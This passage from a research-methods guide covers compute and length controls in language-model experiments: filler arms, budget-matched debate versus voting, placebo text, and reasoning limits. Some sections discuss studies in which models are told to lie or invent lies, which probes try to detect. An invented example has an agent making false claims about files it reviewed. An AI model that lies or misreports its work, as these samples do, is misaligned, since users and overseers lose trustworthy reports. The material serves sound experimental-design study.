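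Wang and Reid also compared solutions that models had written themselves. They sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired short solutions with longer ones that had at least 1.5 times as many tokens and, according to another language model, followed the same plan. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the longer solutions of 13 independently trained reasoning models were 0.5 points less accurate on average. For a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs), the longer solutions were 1.9 points more accurate.

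In that family, the extra tokens in successful long solutions were more likely to be used to check or test an answer, while elaboration alone did not distinguish successes from failures. The models chose these lengths themselves, so unknown differences between the solutions could have affected the comparison. The experiment with irrelevant text, in which the researchers assigned the lengths, also suggests that length alone explains little of the benefit. Computation may still be important, because checking an answer is itself a computation that needs tokens.

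### Running a filler control

A filler arm should use several kinds of filler, such as dots, a counting sequence and a list of words, because any one of them may be unusually helpful or harmful. The researcher should choose the fillers in advance and report every result, since the best of 17 fillers will often look good by chance. If the prompt contains solved examples, they should include the same filler, as they did in both 2026 studies.

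The length of the filler also needs care, because Brauer and colleagues found that gains grew with the amount of filler, levelled off and then declined. Testing a single length can therefore miss an effect. They measured length by counting dots, letters or numbers, but in their tests a number could take two tokens where a dot took one. Baherwani and colleagues instead used each model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, to keep the lengths about equal. Experiments should include one length that matches the number of tokens the treatment adds, as well as shorter and longer ones.

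Researchers should test filler both before and after the question, and include a condition with no filler. With an open model, they can also mask attention from the filler tokens to the question. If the treatment adds a document, coherent placebo text is a closer match than dots. If it adds more samples or rounds of debate, the control should use the same amount of compute.

Experimenters also need to check that the model answers without reasoning. When Baherwani and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 to write the counting sequence itself on the arithmetic task, about 60 per cent of its outputs contained visible reasoning. They discarded those outputs, which can leave an easier set of problems. The model scored 67.4 per cent on the rest, compared with 57.0 and 58.3 per cent under two settings that prevented nearly all visible reasoning. This distortion is almost as large as the whole gain from filler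 on that task.

The researchers solved the problem for Opus 4.5 by supplying the first word of its answer. The interface to its successor, Opus 4.6, did not allow this, and when Opus 4.6 had to write the sequence, about 90 per cent of its outputs contained reasoning. Its apparent gain of 30 points on arithmetic is therefore unreliable.

If filler has no effect, the researcher can check whether it could have had one by running the same filler on a task where it is known to help that model. If it helps there but not on the task under study, extra parallel computation becomes a less likely explanation for the treatment's effect. The task must also leave room for improvement. GPT-5.5 had almost none on the arithmetic problems, because it already solved 99.8 per cent of them without filler. Qwen3-235B solved only 11 per cent, but filler did not improve its score.

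This check could miss even a large effect on serial reasoning, because dots do not let a model build on its own written results. The researcher in the invented example would therefore have to measure the agent's thinking tokens even with a filler arm.

Researchers should repeat these checks on every new model, even within the same family. With ten solved examples and one of the filler lengths tested, all 17 kinds of filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication. When Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B the same problems with about 100 tokens of animal names, its accuracy fell from 90.6 per cent to zero because it had stopped using the short answer format and started writing at length. A researcher could discover this by reading a few of the model's outputs.

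## Giving every method the same budget of tokens, samples and calls

Filler gives a model more positions to compute in, but many treatments go further and give it more attempts at the task. In a debate, for example, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. If the final answer is better than the answer from a single run, the discussion may have helped, or the model may just have benefited from several tries. To keep the extra attempts but remove the discussion, experimenters usually use a majority vote as the control, sampling several independent answers from one model and taking the most common one.

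How many samples the vote should get depends on what the experimenter wants to match.

### What to count

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a way of comparing systems of several communicating agents with a single agent, and counts six resources:

- *Thinking tokens*, added up over all calls.
- *Total tokens*, which include everything the model reads and writes in all its calls.
- *Cost*, in money.
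- *Latency*, or how long the method takes.
- *Samples*, meaning independent attempts at the task.
- *Tool calls*, such as searches or runs of a test program.

A method can make more calls to the model than it produces independent samples. Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten calls but produce only five independent samples, because each agent reads the others' answers before answering again.

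An experiment can hardly match all six resources at once. Twenty independent samples can run at the same time, while the second round of a debate has to wait for the first, so a vote over the samples will often finish sooner than a debate that uses the same number of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks researchers to choose which resources to match before they see any results, to compare each one separately, and to mark any unmeasured resource as unreported rather than zero.

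### When a gain counts

Even a single resource is difficult to match exactly, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that an unequal comparison can still be conclusive, depending on which side used more. A method's gain counts only if the baseline it beat used at least as much of the chosen resource. If a baseline used no more than the method and did at least as well, the gain is ruled out. If the method beats a baseline that used less, the result is undetermined, because the baseline might have caught up with a larger budget.

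It is easier to show that debate has no advantage over a single agent than to show that it has one. The best single-agent method within the debate's budget must be at least as good as any that uses less, since it does not have to use the whole budget. If a vote over a single agent's samples matches the debate with a smaller budget, the debate has no advantage over that best method. Beating one vote that uses the full budget shows less, because a single agent might have used the same tokens better in some other way.

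Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with voting on 14 pairings of a model and a benchmark. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, average accuracy was 67.0 per cent for a single run, 71.5 for a debate among five agents over two rounds, and 74.7 for a majority vote over five samples. With only the single run for comparison, debate seems to add 4.5 points. But the five votes were the answers that the debaters had given before they read one another's, so the vote was already part of the debate and must have used less. It also did better, which on average rules out a gain from the discussion. The 4.5 points divide as follows, with differences taken before rounding:

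4.5 = 7.6 − 3.1

On average, taking a vote added 7.6 points, and letting the agents then debate removed 3.1. Debate scored higher than the vote in 6 of the 14 pairings, but the vote used less compute, so these 6 results don't show whether debate would still score higher on an equal budget.

### How many samples equal one debate

To credit a debate with a gain in those six pairings, the experimenter would need a larger vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of independent samples, *k*, that use as many total tokens as one debate:

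k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

*K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt. *KT* is the number of calls. The rest of the formula covers the messages that agents read, since in every round after the first, each agent reads *K* − 1 messages from the previous round.

For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, this gives:

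k = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10 + 10 = 20

Suppose five agents debate for two rounds, and the prompt and each answer are 400 tokens long. In the first round, each agent reads the prompt and writes an answer, which uses 800 tokens per agent, or 4,000 in total. In the second round, each agent reads the prompt and the other four agents' answers and then writes a new answer, which uses 2,400 tokens per agent, or 12,000 in total. The debate uses 16,000 tokens altogether, enough for a vote with 20 samples of 800 tokens each. A vote with one sample per agent would have a quarter of the debate's tokens, and a vote with one sample per call would have half.

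This number depends heavily on the design. If answers make up a tenth of a sample's tokens, the same debate uses as many tokens as 12 samples. With three rounds and *r* still at 0.5, it uses as many as 35, or about 53 if every agent rereads all messages from earlier rounds, including its own. The formula also assumes that answers stay the same length. It is useful for planning a vote, but the experimenter should check the match against the tokens both methods actually used.

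### Published gains under a stronger baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the directional rule to the published tables of nine studies, which contain 516 different multi-agent configurations. In 356 of them (69 per cent), a baseline did at least as well as the multi-agent system while using no more of a known resource. In 51 (10 per cent), the multi-agent system beat a baseline that had the same limit or used more of the resource. The other 109 were undetermined.

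Five of the studies compared the same multi-agent systems with both a single run and a set of independent samples. The multi-agent system beat the single run in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat the independent samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 of those 53 leads over the single run clearly exceeded sampling noise, so most of them were not well supported even before budgets were matched.

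The percentages do not describe research on multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were already sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the configurations. Some systems may also have been badly set up. One framework scored between 5 and 25 per cent on six benchmarks where the same model on its own scored between 40 and 86, which looks more like a broken program than an effect of communication. Only two of the studies enforced a shared limit on a resource. In those two, several agents did worse by 1.2 points on average, compared with 5.1 points against sampled baselines with unmatched resources. The audit shows that a single run is a poor baseline, but it does not reliably estimate how often communication helps.

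Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. A single run scored 40.8 per cent. A three-round debate among five copies scored 56.7 per cent and used nearly 20,000 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1 per cent with about 14,000. The difference between the debate and the vote was small enough to be chance, with a 95 per cent interval from −6.5 to +3.5 points.

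The experiment also included a placebo debate, which scored 55.0 per cent. In it, each agent read messages about other questions instead of its peers' answers to the current one. The real debate scored nearly 16 points higher than a single run but only 1.7 points higher than the placebo, and this smaller difference is the effect of the messages' content.

### A matched baseline can be a bad one

A second task in the same experiment shows why matching the budget is not always enough. Five agents had to choose the best of four candidates using ten criteria. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. The other six together favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of them. An agent that read its own evidence correctly would choose the wrong candidate, so the agents had to pool their evidence to find the right one. The results over 200 questions were as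 follows.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
| Vote over five partial views | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 partial views | 1.0 | 23,002 |
| Debate with partial views | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Placebo debate with partial views | 24.8 | 34,819 |

The debate beat a vote with almost the same number of tokens by 17 points, but this is weaker evidence for communication than it appears, because anything that disturbed the agents' first choice would have moved the score up towards chance. A vote strengthens the most common answer, which here was wrong, so more samples made the vote worse. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, and the placebo debate came close to that. When an agent and all four of its peers favoured the wrong candidate, the agent changed its mind 4 per cent of the time in the real debate and 63 per cent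 of the time after reading messages about other questions.

The placebo debate does not isolate what the messages' content added, because it used many more tokens than the real debate and its messages named the same four candidates. Even so, its score makes it hard to claim that the agents pooled their evidence. A vote with the same budget as the debate can also be an unfair control, because extra samples can lower the vote's score. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting the baseline's best score with any smaller number of samples. For the partial views, that score was 14.8 per cent, which reduces the debate's lead to 3.5 points, with an interval that includes zero.

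Voting causes the same problem in studies of behaviour. If an agent makes a false claim in 60 per cent of its runs, a majority vote over five independent runs will produce one about 68 per cent of the time. For such outcomes, longer reasoning within a single run is usually a better way to match computation.

### One agent with the whole budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, matched thinking tokens, leaving out prompts and final answers. They used questions that require several facts in sequence, from two collections called FRAMES and MuSiQue, and four models from three families. A single agent received the entire budget. The five multi-agent designs had to divide it:

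- a planner and a chain of workers, each of whom continued from the last
- workers on separate parts of the question
- workers with different roles, such as sceptic and fact-finder
- two debaters
- independent workers whose answers a judge chose between

At every budget above the smallest, 100 tokens, the single agent was either the most accurate or not clearly less accurate than the best method. Several agents did better at 100 tokens, but that was too few for either approach to produce useful reasoning. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates from the study's figures that debate led by 7.7 points at 100 tokens, but trailed by 1.2 at 500 and by 2.3 to 3.5 between 1,000 and 10,000.

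Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect this. The messages that agents exchange come from the context they started with, so the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than that context does. In symbols, if *Y* is the answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who can predict the answer from the messages could do so from the context, by first writing the same messages.

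This holds for an ideal reader, but language models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long document or be distracted by irrelevant text. The inequality does not guarantee that a single agent extracts more from a long, noisy context than a group whose members each filter part of it. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that several agents become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, or when the agents are allowed more computation. An experiment that tests only short, clean questions leaves out the conditions in which communication is most likely to help.

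Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three other possible sources of a real advantage. Agents may hold different evidence, an outside check such as software tests may catch their mistakes, or different models may make different errors. Each needs a suitable baseline. For example, a single agent should get the same software tests, and a mixed group of models should be compared with a plain vote over the same models. None of the comparisons in the audit's averages included these controls.

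### Reading earlier attempts or starting afresh

A model can also combine several attempts by reading them all and writing a new answer. If it finds the right answer after reading four wrong ones, it may have put together the sound parts of the failed solutions, or it may have solved the problem afresh because it had another chance. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), Farmanfarmaian separates these explanations with a control in which the same model attempts the problem again without seeing any earlier solutions.

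The study used a model with 4 billion parameters and 60 competition mathematics problems. Farmanfarmaian sampled solutions to each problem and assembled them into 472 sets of four, sorted by how many of the four were correct. Both arms had the same sampling settings and an output limit of 16,384 tokens. The percentages of correct answers, averaged over problems, were as follows.

| Correct solutions in the set | Model reads the four solutions | Fresh attempt | Vote over the four answers |
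|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Exactly one | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When shown four wrong solutions, the model found the right answer 15.5 per cent of the time, but it did better in the control, where it had not seen them. Without the control, the 15.5 per cent would look like successful recombination, because a method that only chose among the four answers would have scored zero.

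When at least two solutions were correct, having the model read the solutions raised accuracy by 29 points over a fresh attempt. But the model may only have picked out an answer that was already there, which a vote could do without generating more text. Voting scored 7.3 points higher than the extra call used to read the solutions, but that difference could be chance, so the study does not show that either method is better. When exactly one solution was correct, reading the solutions gave much higher average accuracy than a vote or a fresh attempt, but the improvement over a fresh attempt did not pass the study's statistical test.

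Farmanfarmaian tested whether the experiment could detect recombination, since otherwise a failure to find it would mean little. In the test problems, the answer was the sum of two numbers, and two different wrong solutions each supplied one of them. The model solved 76.7 per cent of these problems when it read the solutions, and none when it saw only their final answers or started from scratch. The experiment can therefore detect very simple recombination, but it might still miss harder kinds, such as picking out a useful step from a flawed proof.

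To find out why wrong solutions did harm, Farmanfarmaian replaced them with solutions of the same length to other problems. Accuracy with this off-topic placebo was 16.4 points lower than for a fresh attempt. Accuracy with the relevant wrong solutions was 4.5 points higher than with the placebo (interval −1.8 to +11.8), so much of the harm may come from having any finished solutions in the prompt, whatever their topic. Of the 192 wrong answers given with the placebo, 104 matched an answer shown in the prompt, even though that answer was to a different problem.

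The main differences persisted when Farmanfarmaian regenerated and rescored the responses, but they come from one small model and one kind of problem. The sorting also required an answer key, so someone using the model would not know in advance whether to show it the earlier solutions.

### Equal limits are not equal use

Both arms of that experiment had the same output limit but used it very differently. The averages for the sets with four wrong solutions are below, along with median times from a smaller sample.

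| | Model reads the four solutions | Fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 18,722 | 218 |
| Output tokens | 1,737 | 8,310 |
| Total tokens | 20,459 | 8,528 |
| Time per call | 13.9 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

Which arm had the larger budget depends on the resource. The fresh attempt was more accurate than the arm that read the wrong solutions and used less than half as many total tokens, so by that measure the comparison rules out a gain from reading them. But the fresh attempt wrote almost five times as many tokens and took four times as long. Its advantage may have come from longer reasoning, which the finished solutions perhaps discouraged in the other arm. The comparison therefore cannot show which arm would have been more accurate if both had reasoned for equally long.

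Reasoning settings create the same difficulty. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested models on ten collections of multiple-choice questions with limits of 1,024, 8,192 or 24,576 reasoning tokens. Raising the limit eightfold, from the lowest setting to the middle one, increased accuracy by only 0.48 to 2.10 points. But at the middle setting the models used just 7 to 20 per cent of their limit, and they used only 342 to 788 of the 7,168 extra tokens available per question. The result shows that a higher limit improved accuracy little on these questions, but not how much eight times as much reasoning would have improved it.

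A model may still reason when its settings request no reasoning. Preet and colleagues found that GPT-5 reasoned on 18.2 per cent of questions when they requested none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no setting that turned reasoning off. They measured the benefit of reasoning only for models whose logs showed no reasoning tokens in the "off" condition. Among these models, reasoning added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.

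Limits can also favour one design over another. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning of a single Gemini 2.5 agent levelled off well below the requested budget, while a group of agents with the same total budget produced more because it made several calls. With 500 tokens, the multi-agent designs had their largest lead over the standard single agent on FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the chain of workers and the debaters both scored 66.0 per cent and the single agent scored 60.0. The single agent may have trailed partly because it left some of its reasoning budget unused.

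Tran and Kiela tried to get more reasoning from the single agent by asking it to identify ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering. This generally helped the Gemini models on MuSiQue, but in the FRAMES comparison above it lowered the single agent's score to 45.0 per cent. Such a request changes the instructions as well as the amount of computation, which may not even increase. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, Llama used slightly fewer tokens with a prompt for extended reasoning than with the ordinary prompt.

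Experimenters should record what each arm used in every run and report it next to the limit. They can also run the baseline with several different budgets and plot accuracy against average use. A fair comparison sets the treatment against the point on this curve where the baseline used the same amount. If the treatment used more than the baseline ever did, experimenters need to run the baseline with larger budgets, because the curve's shape beyond the last point is a guess.

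### When longer thinking is part of the mechanism

Matching computation can remove part of the treatment. Suppose that asking a model to reflect improves its answers because it makes the model think for longer. A control that makes the model think equally long in both arms may then find no difference, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that reflection does nothing. In this case the extra computation is part of how reflection works, not a separate cause that happened to accompany it.

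The answer is to report two effects. The total effect compares the treatment with the baseline while each uses as much computation as it normally would. The effect at equal use compares the treatment with a baseline that has been given the same amount. They are related as follows:

total effect = effect at equal use + effect of the extra computation on the baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divides the gain from debate this way, but warns that the equation is a form of accounting and does not by itself identify causes. In Choi, Zhu and Li's figures, the total effect of debate was 4.5 points, but its effect relative to the vote was −3.1 points. The vote used fewer tokens than the debate, so a single agent with the same budget as the debate might have done better than the vote. The −3.1 is therefore the most favourable estimate of what the discussion added.

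Someone deciding whether to use a treatment may care mainly about its total effect and its cost. If reflection adds ten points overall but nothing when the comparison method gets the same budget, it still works as a way to make a model use more computation, though a larger vote may do the same for less money. The result does not support the claim that reflection improves answers in a way that the same amount of ordinary reasoning would not.

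In the invented example, suppose the agent uses 400 thinking tokens with the care prompt and 900 with the people prompt, and makes fewer false claims with the people prompt. The drop in false claims is the total effect of mentioning the night staff. The extra 500 tokens are part of the explanation if the researcher claims that this mention makes the agent check its work more thoroughly, but they are a competing explanation if the researcher claims that it makes the agent more reluctant to mislead people.

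To estimate the effect at equal token use, the researcher could add the same instruction to both prompts, asking the agent to go through all twelve files in its reasoning before it writes. The researcher could then compare thinking tokens to check whether the two arms had become equal. If they had and the people prompt still produced fewer false claims, longer reasoning could not fully explain the effect. If the difference disappeared, the researcher would need to check that false claims were still common enough for a difference to appear, because an agent that goes through every file may make almost none with either prompt.

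The researcher could instead limit both arms to 400 tokens. This might give a different answer, because the mention of people could matter only when the agent has enough tokens to reason about it. A factorial design with both prompts and both amounts of reasoning would test this. A limit can also cut the reasoning off partway, as happened with Tran and Kiela's smallest budget, so the researcher should count how often each arm reaches it.

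The researcher has to set the amount of reasoning before the run and confirm it afterwards. Comparing only those existing runs that happened to have similar numbers of thinking tokens can mislead, because the prompt affects how long the agent reasons. With the care prompt, the agent may reach 900 tokens only when it has noticed the damaged files, while with the people prompt it may do so routinely. Runs of equal length would then come from different situations, and random assignment would no longer make the arms comparable.

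## Controlling for the length and position of added text

Two arms can use the same number of thinking tokens and still differ in how much text the model has to read. Many treatments add whole documents, solved examples or records of earlier attempts. This text can change behaviour without telling the model anything useful, in at least four ways:

- It lengthens the input, perhaps beyond what was common in training.
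- It moves the question, or separates it from the facts needed to answer it.
- It competes for attention. The attention that a position gives to the rest of the prompt is a fixed total, so whatever the new text receives comes from somewhere else.
- It changes what kind of document the prompt seems to be. After three pages of fiction, a model may answer a factual question as a character would.

Placebo text of the same length, in the same place, controls for these effects.

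### When length alone does harm

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by putting irrelevant essays between the evidence and the question. They tested whether models could still find the evidence by asking them, in separate runs, to recite the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as with short inputs. Its accuracy on these problems still fell by 24.2 per cent, so a failure to find the evidence could not explain most of the loss.

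The researchers then replaced the essays with less distracting material. They tested Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on four tasks, with up to about 30,000 tokens added to each input.

| Added material | Position | Loss of accuracy, in points | What could still cause the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | Between evidence and question | 7 to 48 | Distance, competition for attention |
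| Spaces | Before the evidence | Up to 20 | Competition for attention |
| Tokens that the model cannot attend to | Between evidence and question | 7.9 to 50 | Distance |

Du and colleagues conclude that length itself harms performance, regardless of distance or distraction. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because no arm removed both distance and competition for attention. Blocking attention may also have disrupted the models by itself. Llama's score on programming problems fell 50 points when attention to the added tokens was blocked, but only 19.4 points when the added tokens were spaces, although blocked tokens should interfere less.

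These are small, old models, and the larger models in the study were steadier. With added spaces, GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 to 8.6 points on school mathematics. But a Claude model fell from 82.2 to 14.6 per cent on multiple-choice questions with four options. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the model may have stopped answering in the required form. The filler experiments showed that a few hundred extra tokens can also help a recent model. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of length on the model and task they are studying.

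Harm from length can also hide a benefit. If a document's facts raise the model's score by ten points and its length lowers the score by ten, the model will score the same with or without the document. Only a comparison with placebo text of equal length would show that the facts helped.

The remedy that Du and colleagues propose also needs a length control. They had the model recite the evidence and then solve the problem from a new, short prompt. When the original prompt contained 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. But it also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent without any essays, so some of the gain probably came from restating the problem or from the extra call to the model.

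### Choosing the placebo text

The best placebo depends on the claim being tested. A placebo that more closely resembles the treatment lets researchers test more rival explanations, but it is also more likely to mislead the model or contain some of the content thought to cause the effect.

| Placebo text | What it holds constant | What could still explain a difference | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
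| Random tokens | Length and position | Grammar, coherence, ordinary vocabulary | To estimate the effect of length on a measure of activations |
| Latin filler | Length, position, the look of ordinary paragraphs | A language the model can use, meaning, topic | When any readable sentence might give a hint |
| Coherent text on another topic | Length, grammar, structure | Relevance to the task | When the treatment is a document or a set of instructions |
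| Text on the same topic without the key fact | Length, structure, topic, tone | The key fact, and anything removed with it | When the claim concerns one fact or instruction |
| Real content from another item | Length, style, format, level of detail | The match between content and item, and harm from the mismatch | When each item has its own feedback, hints or documents |

Random tokens are the easiest to produce, but a model may treat them as a sign that the input is damaged. Converting them to text and tokenizing it again can also change their number, so the experimenter should count them in the final prompt. Latin filler text (lorem ipsum) looks more natural and appears in some tests of introspection. But it isn't meaningless to a model, which has probably seen the same passages on many unfinished web pages and may mistake the prompt for a template.

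Coherent text, such as the office-supply guide in the study of data-science skills, avoids both problems. But a model may ignore an obviously irrelevant document and read a relevant one closely. If the real document then does better, its topic alone may have made the model take more care.

Researchers can test this possibility by adding text on the same topic. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compares prompts that explain particular persuasion strategies with a general request to judge how persuasive an argument is. To control for length, the researchers expanded the general request without mentioning any strategy, then had a language model write five paraphrases. All six versions were longer than the average strategy prompt. Using several wordings protects against one that is unusually good or bad. Making the control longer than the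 treatment is cautious only if length helps, because a control harmed by its length would give the treatment an unfair advantage.

Real content from another item is often the closest match, because nobody has to write an imitation. Researchers can shuffle the content so that no item keeps its own, as *Form, Not Content?* did with error information. They should also check that the borrowed content isn't correct for the new item by chance. When Farmanfarmaian showed a model solutions to other problems, he chose those closest in word count and excluded any whose answer was also correct for the target problem. The model often copied the answers anyway, so experiments with this kind of placebo also need a baseline without the added text.

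An experimenter who can run several placebos can use random tokens, off-topic text and text on the same topic. Comparing each arm with the next, from no added text through the placebos to the text containing the key fact, then estimates the effects of length, coherence, topic and the key fact, in that order. The added text should appear in the same place and carry the same label in every arm, because a paragraph in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, may have a different effect from the same paragraph in a user's message. If the claim is about information in general, the experimenter should run the whole set with the text before the question and again with the text after it.

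### Subtracting the effect of random text

The placebo can matter even when the outcome is measured inside the model. Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before a question, usually improves a model's performance but sometimes worsens it. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested what he calls the distortion hypothesis, that the examples push the model's activations away from the right answer. If the hypothesis is correct, the models whose activations move furthest should benefit least from the examples.

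Ovcharov measured the activations at the position where the model gives its answer, with and without the examples:

shift = 1 − cos(activations without examples, activations with examples)

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a shift of zero means no change of direction. But the examples made the prompts five to eight times as long. Ovcharov therefore replaced them with random text of equal length, measured the shift again, and subtracted:

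content effect = shift with examples − shift with random text

For Llama 3.3 70B, the full shift was 0.319 and random text produced a shift of 0.252, or 79 per cent of it, leaving a difference of 0.067. For Granite 8B, random text reproduced only 14 per cent of the shift. The study's abstract says that length accounts for 40 to 79 per cent of the shift, but its table shows a range of 11 to 79 per cent, with only three of the 12 models above 40.

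Ten models gave valid answers on the main task, sorting news articles by topic. The distortion hypothesis predicts that models whose activations change more will benefit less from the examples. However, models whose activations changed more because of the examples' content tended to improve more (ρ = 0.648, p = 0.043). On a second task, predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, the correlation was 0.588 (p = 0.074).

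The control made less difference than the study suggests. Ovcharov contrasts 0.648 with a correlation of 0.20 for the raw shift, but the two figures appear to be different kinds of correlation. The 0.648 is a rank correlation, and the rank correlation for the raw shift, calculated from the table, is about 0.42. The raw data were therefore already evidence against the distortion hypothesis, and subtracting the random-text shift strengthened that evidence. Much of the increase from 0.42 to 0.648 comes from Llama, the only model that did worse on the news task with examples. It had the fifth-largest raw shift of the ten models but the smallest content effect.

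The correlation across the ten models also depends heavily on individual models. Without Llama, it falls to about 0.52. Ovcharov reports that it falls to 0.50 without Granite, but by the table's figures it rises to about 0.87, because Granite had the largest content effect but a middling benefit.

Ovcharov also stopped Llama's final position from attending to the examples. Accuracy rose from 55.9 to 59.3 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent with no examples. He takes this as evidence that the examples' content lowered accuracy and their length raised it. However, the test used 204 articles, so blocking attention gave only seven more correct answers than leaving it on, and two more than using no examples.

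Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in grammar and vocabulary as well as information, so his content effect includes any effect that fluent text would have had regardless of its information. He suggests shuffled examples and examples with wrong labels as closer controls. The subtraction is also weak because the sizes of shifts in different directions do not add up. For example, someone who walks three kilometres east and then four north ends up five kilometres from the start rather than seven.

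Length can also distort measures of the text itself. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) re-examines a reported difference between political groups on Reddit in how similar their members' comments had become. The researchers replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, regardless of author, topic or date. Over fifty repetitions, the replacement comments reproduced an average of 81 per cent of the difference. The study examined human writing, but the same measure could mislead an experimenter whose treatment makes a model's answers longer or shorter.

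### Explanations that survived a length control

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for an internal sign that a model is saying something it knows to be false. He told models to play a role in which a false statement was true, and compared their activations with those for honest answers about the same facts. His measure, residual rank, treats the activations in a layer as a table with one row per token and calculates how much of it lies outside its eight strongest patterns:

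residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

Each σ is the strength of one pattern. The prompts with instructions to lie were longer, and longer prompts add rows, which can add patterns. Nyoma therefore repeated the test on 20 geographical facts with a small Qwen model, adding the word "Note:" to the honest prompts until the lengths matched.

| | Honest answer | Lie | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
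| Original lengths | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.489 |
| Matched lengths | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.326 |

The padding removed about a third of the ratio's excess over 1. The lie still had the higher residual rank in all 20 pairs, so length as Nyoma controlled it did not explain the whole difference. But one word repeated many times probably adds fewer new patterns than the varied sentences of a role-play instruction, so the control may have underestimated the effect of length. The control also left the role-play in only one arm.

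Another of Nyoma's experiments comes closer to a matched control. He had two other models play a game in which they had to either make the user believe something false or help a teammate with the truth. The two prompts were nearly equal in length, and the models invented their own lies. The lie had the higher residual rank for all 24 facts that one model lied about and all 11 that the other lied about. But the prompts set different goals, which might alter the activations whether or not the model lies.

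In one case, the padding itself probably affected the result. Nyoma trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise lies in the Qwen model and tested it on Phi-3, a model from another family. The probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random lie as more deceptive than a random honest answer. Padding to match the lengths reduced this score from 0.96 to nearly zero. If the probe had only been detecting length, the score should have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, the probe now rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies, so the repeated word used as padding had probably changed Phi-3's activations beyond matching the lengths. Nyoma leaves the question open and proposes measuring only the tokens of the answer.

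A length control gave a clearer result in a study of models that read both images and text. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 920 picture-based questions that all 11 of their models had answered correctly. They then added a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer, and repeated this with new paragraphs over four rounds. They also tested two of the models with neutral paragraphs of equal length and, separately, with misinformation in the first round only. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

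| Added paragraphs | Qwen, round 1 | Qwen, round 4 | GPT-4o, round 1 | GPT-4o, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation every round | 64.4 | 56.6 | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Misinformation once, then neutral | 64.3 | 61.5 | 70.1 | 68.7 |
| Neutral every round | 97.8 | 95.2 | 99.2 | 97.0 |

Qwen's accuracy was 100 per cent before any paragraph was added, so its loss in the first round consists of 33.4 points from the content of the misinformation and 2.2 from adding a paragraph at all. Even the 2.2 may overstate the effect of length, because the researchers chose questions that every model had answered correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky, so a few would probably have changed on a second attempt without any added text. The middle row also shows that most of the loss came from the first exposure.

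Length is therefore a poor explanation for these errors, but the misinformation could have caused them in more than one way. The paragraphs named a wrong option, contradicted the right one and often gave invented evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 26.4 per cent when the paragraph only insisted on the wrong answer, compared with 79.6 to 87.4 per cent when it offered an argument, a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal. For GPT-4o, contradiction may have mattered more than false evidence. Qwen, however, scored 81.8 per cent after insistence and 42.6 per cent after a false argument. A neutral paragraph cannot separate the effects of contradiction and false evidence, because it does not disagree with the model.

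### One model on two harnesses

Sometimes the added text is the model's own record of what it has done. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's tools to preserve reasoning and condense long histories.

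These two scores come from different reasoning settings, so the comparison is fairer at equal settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
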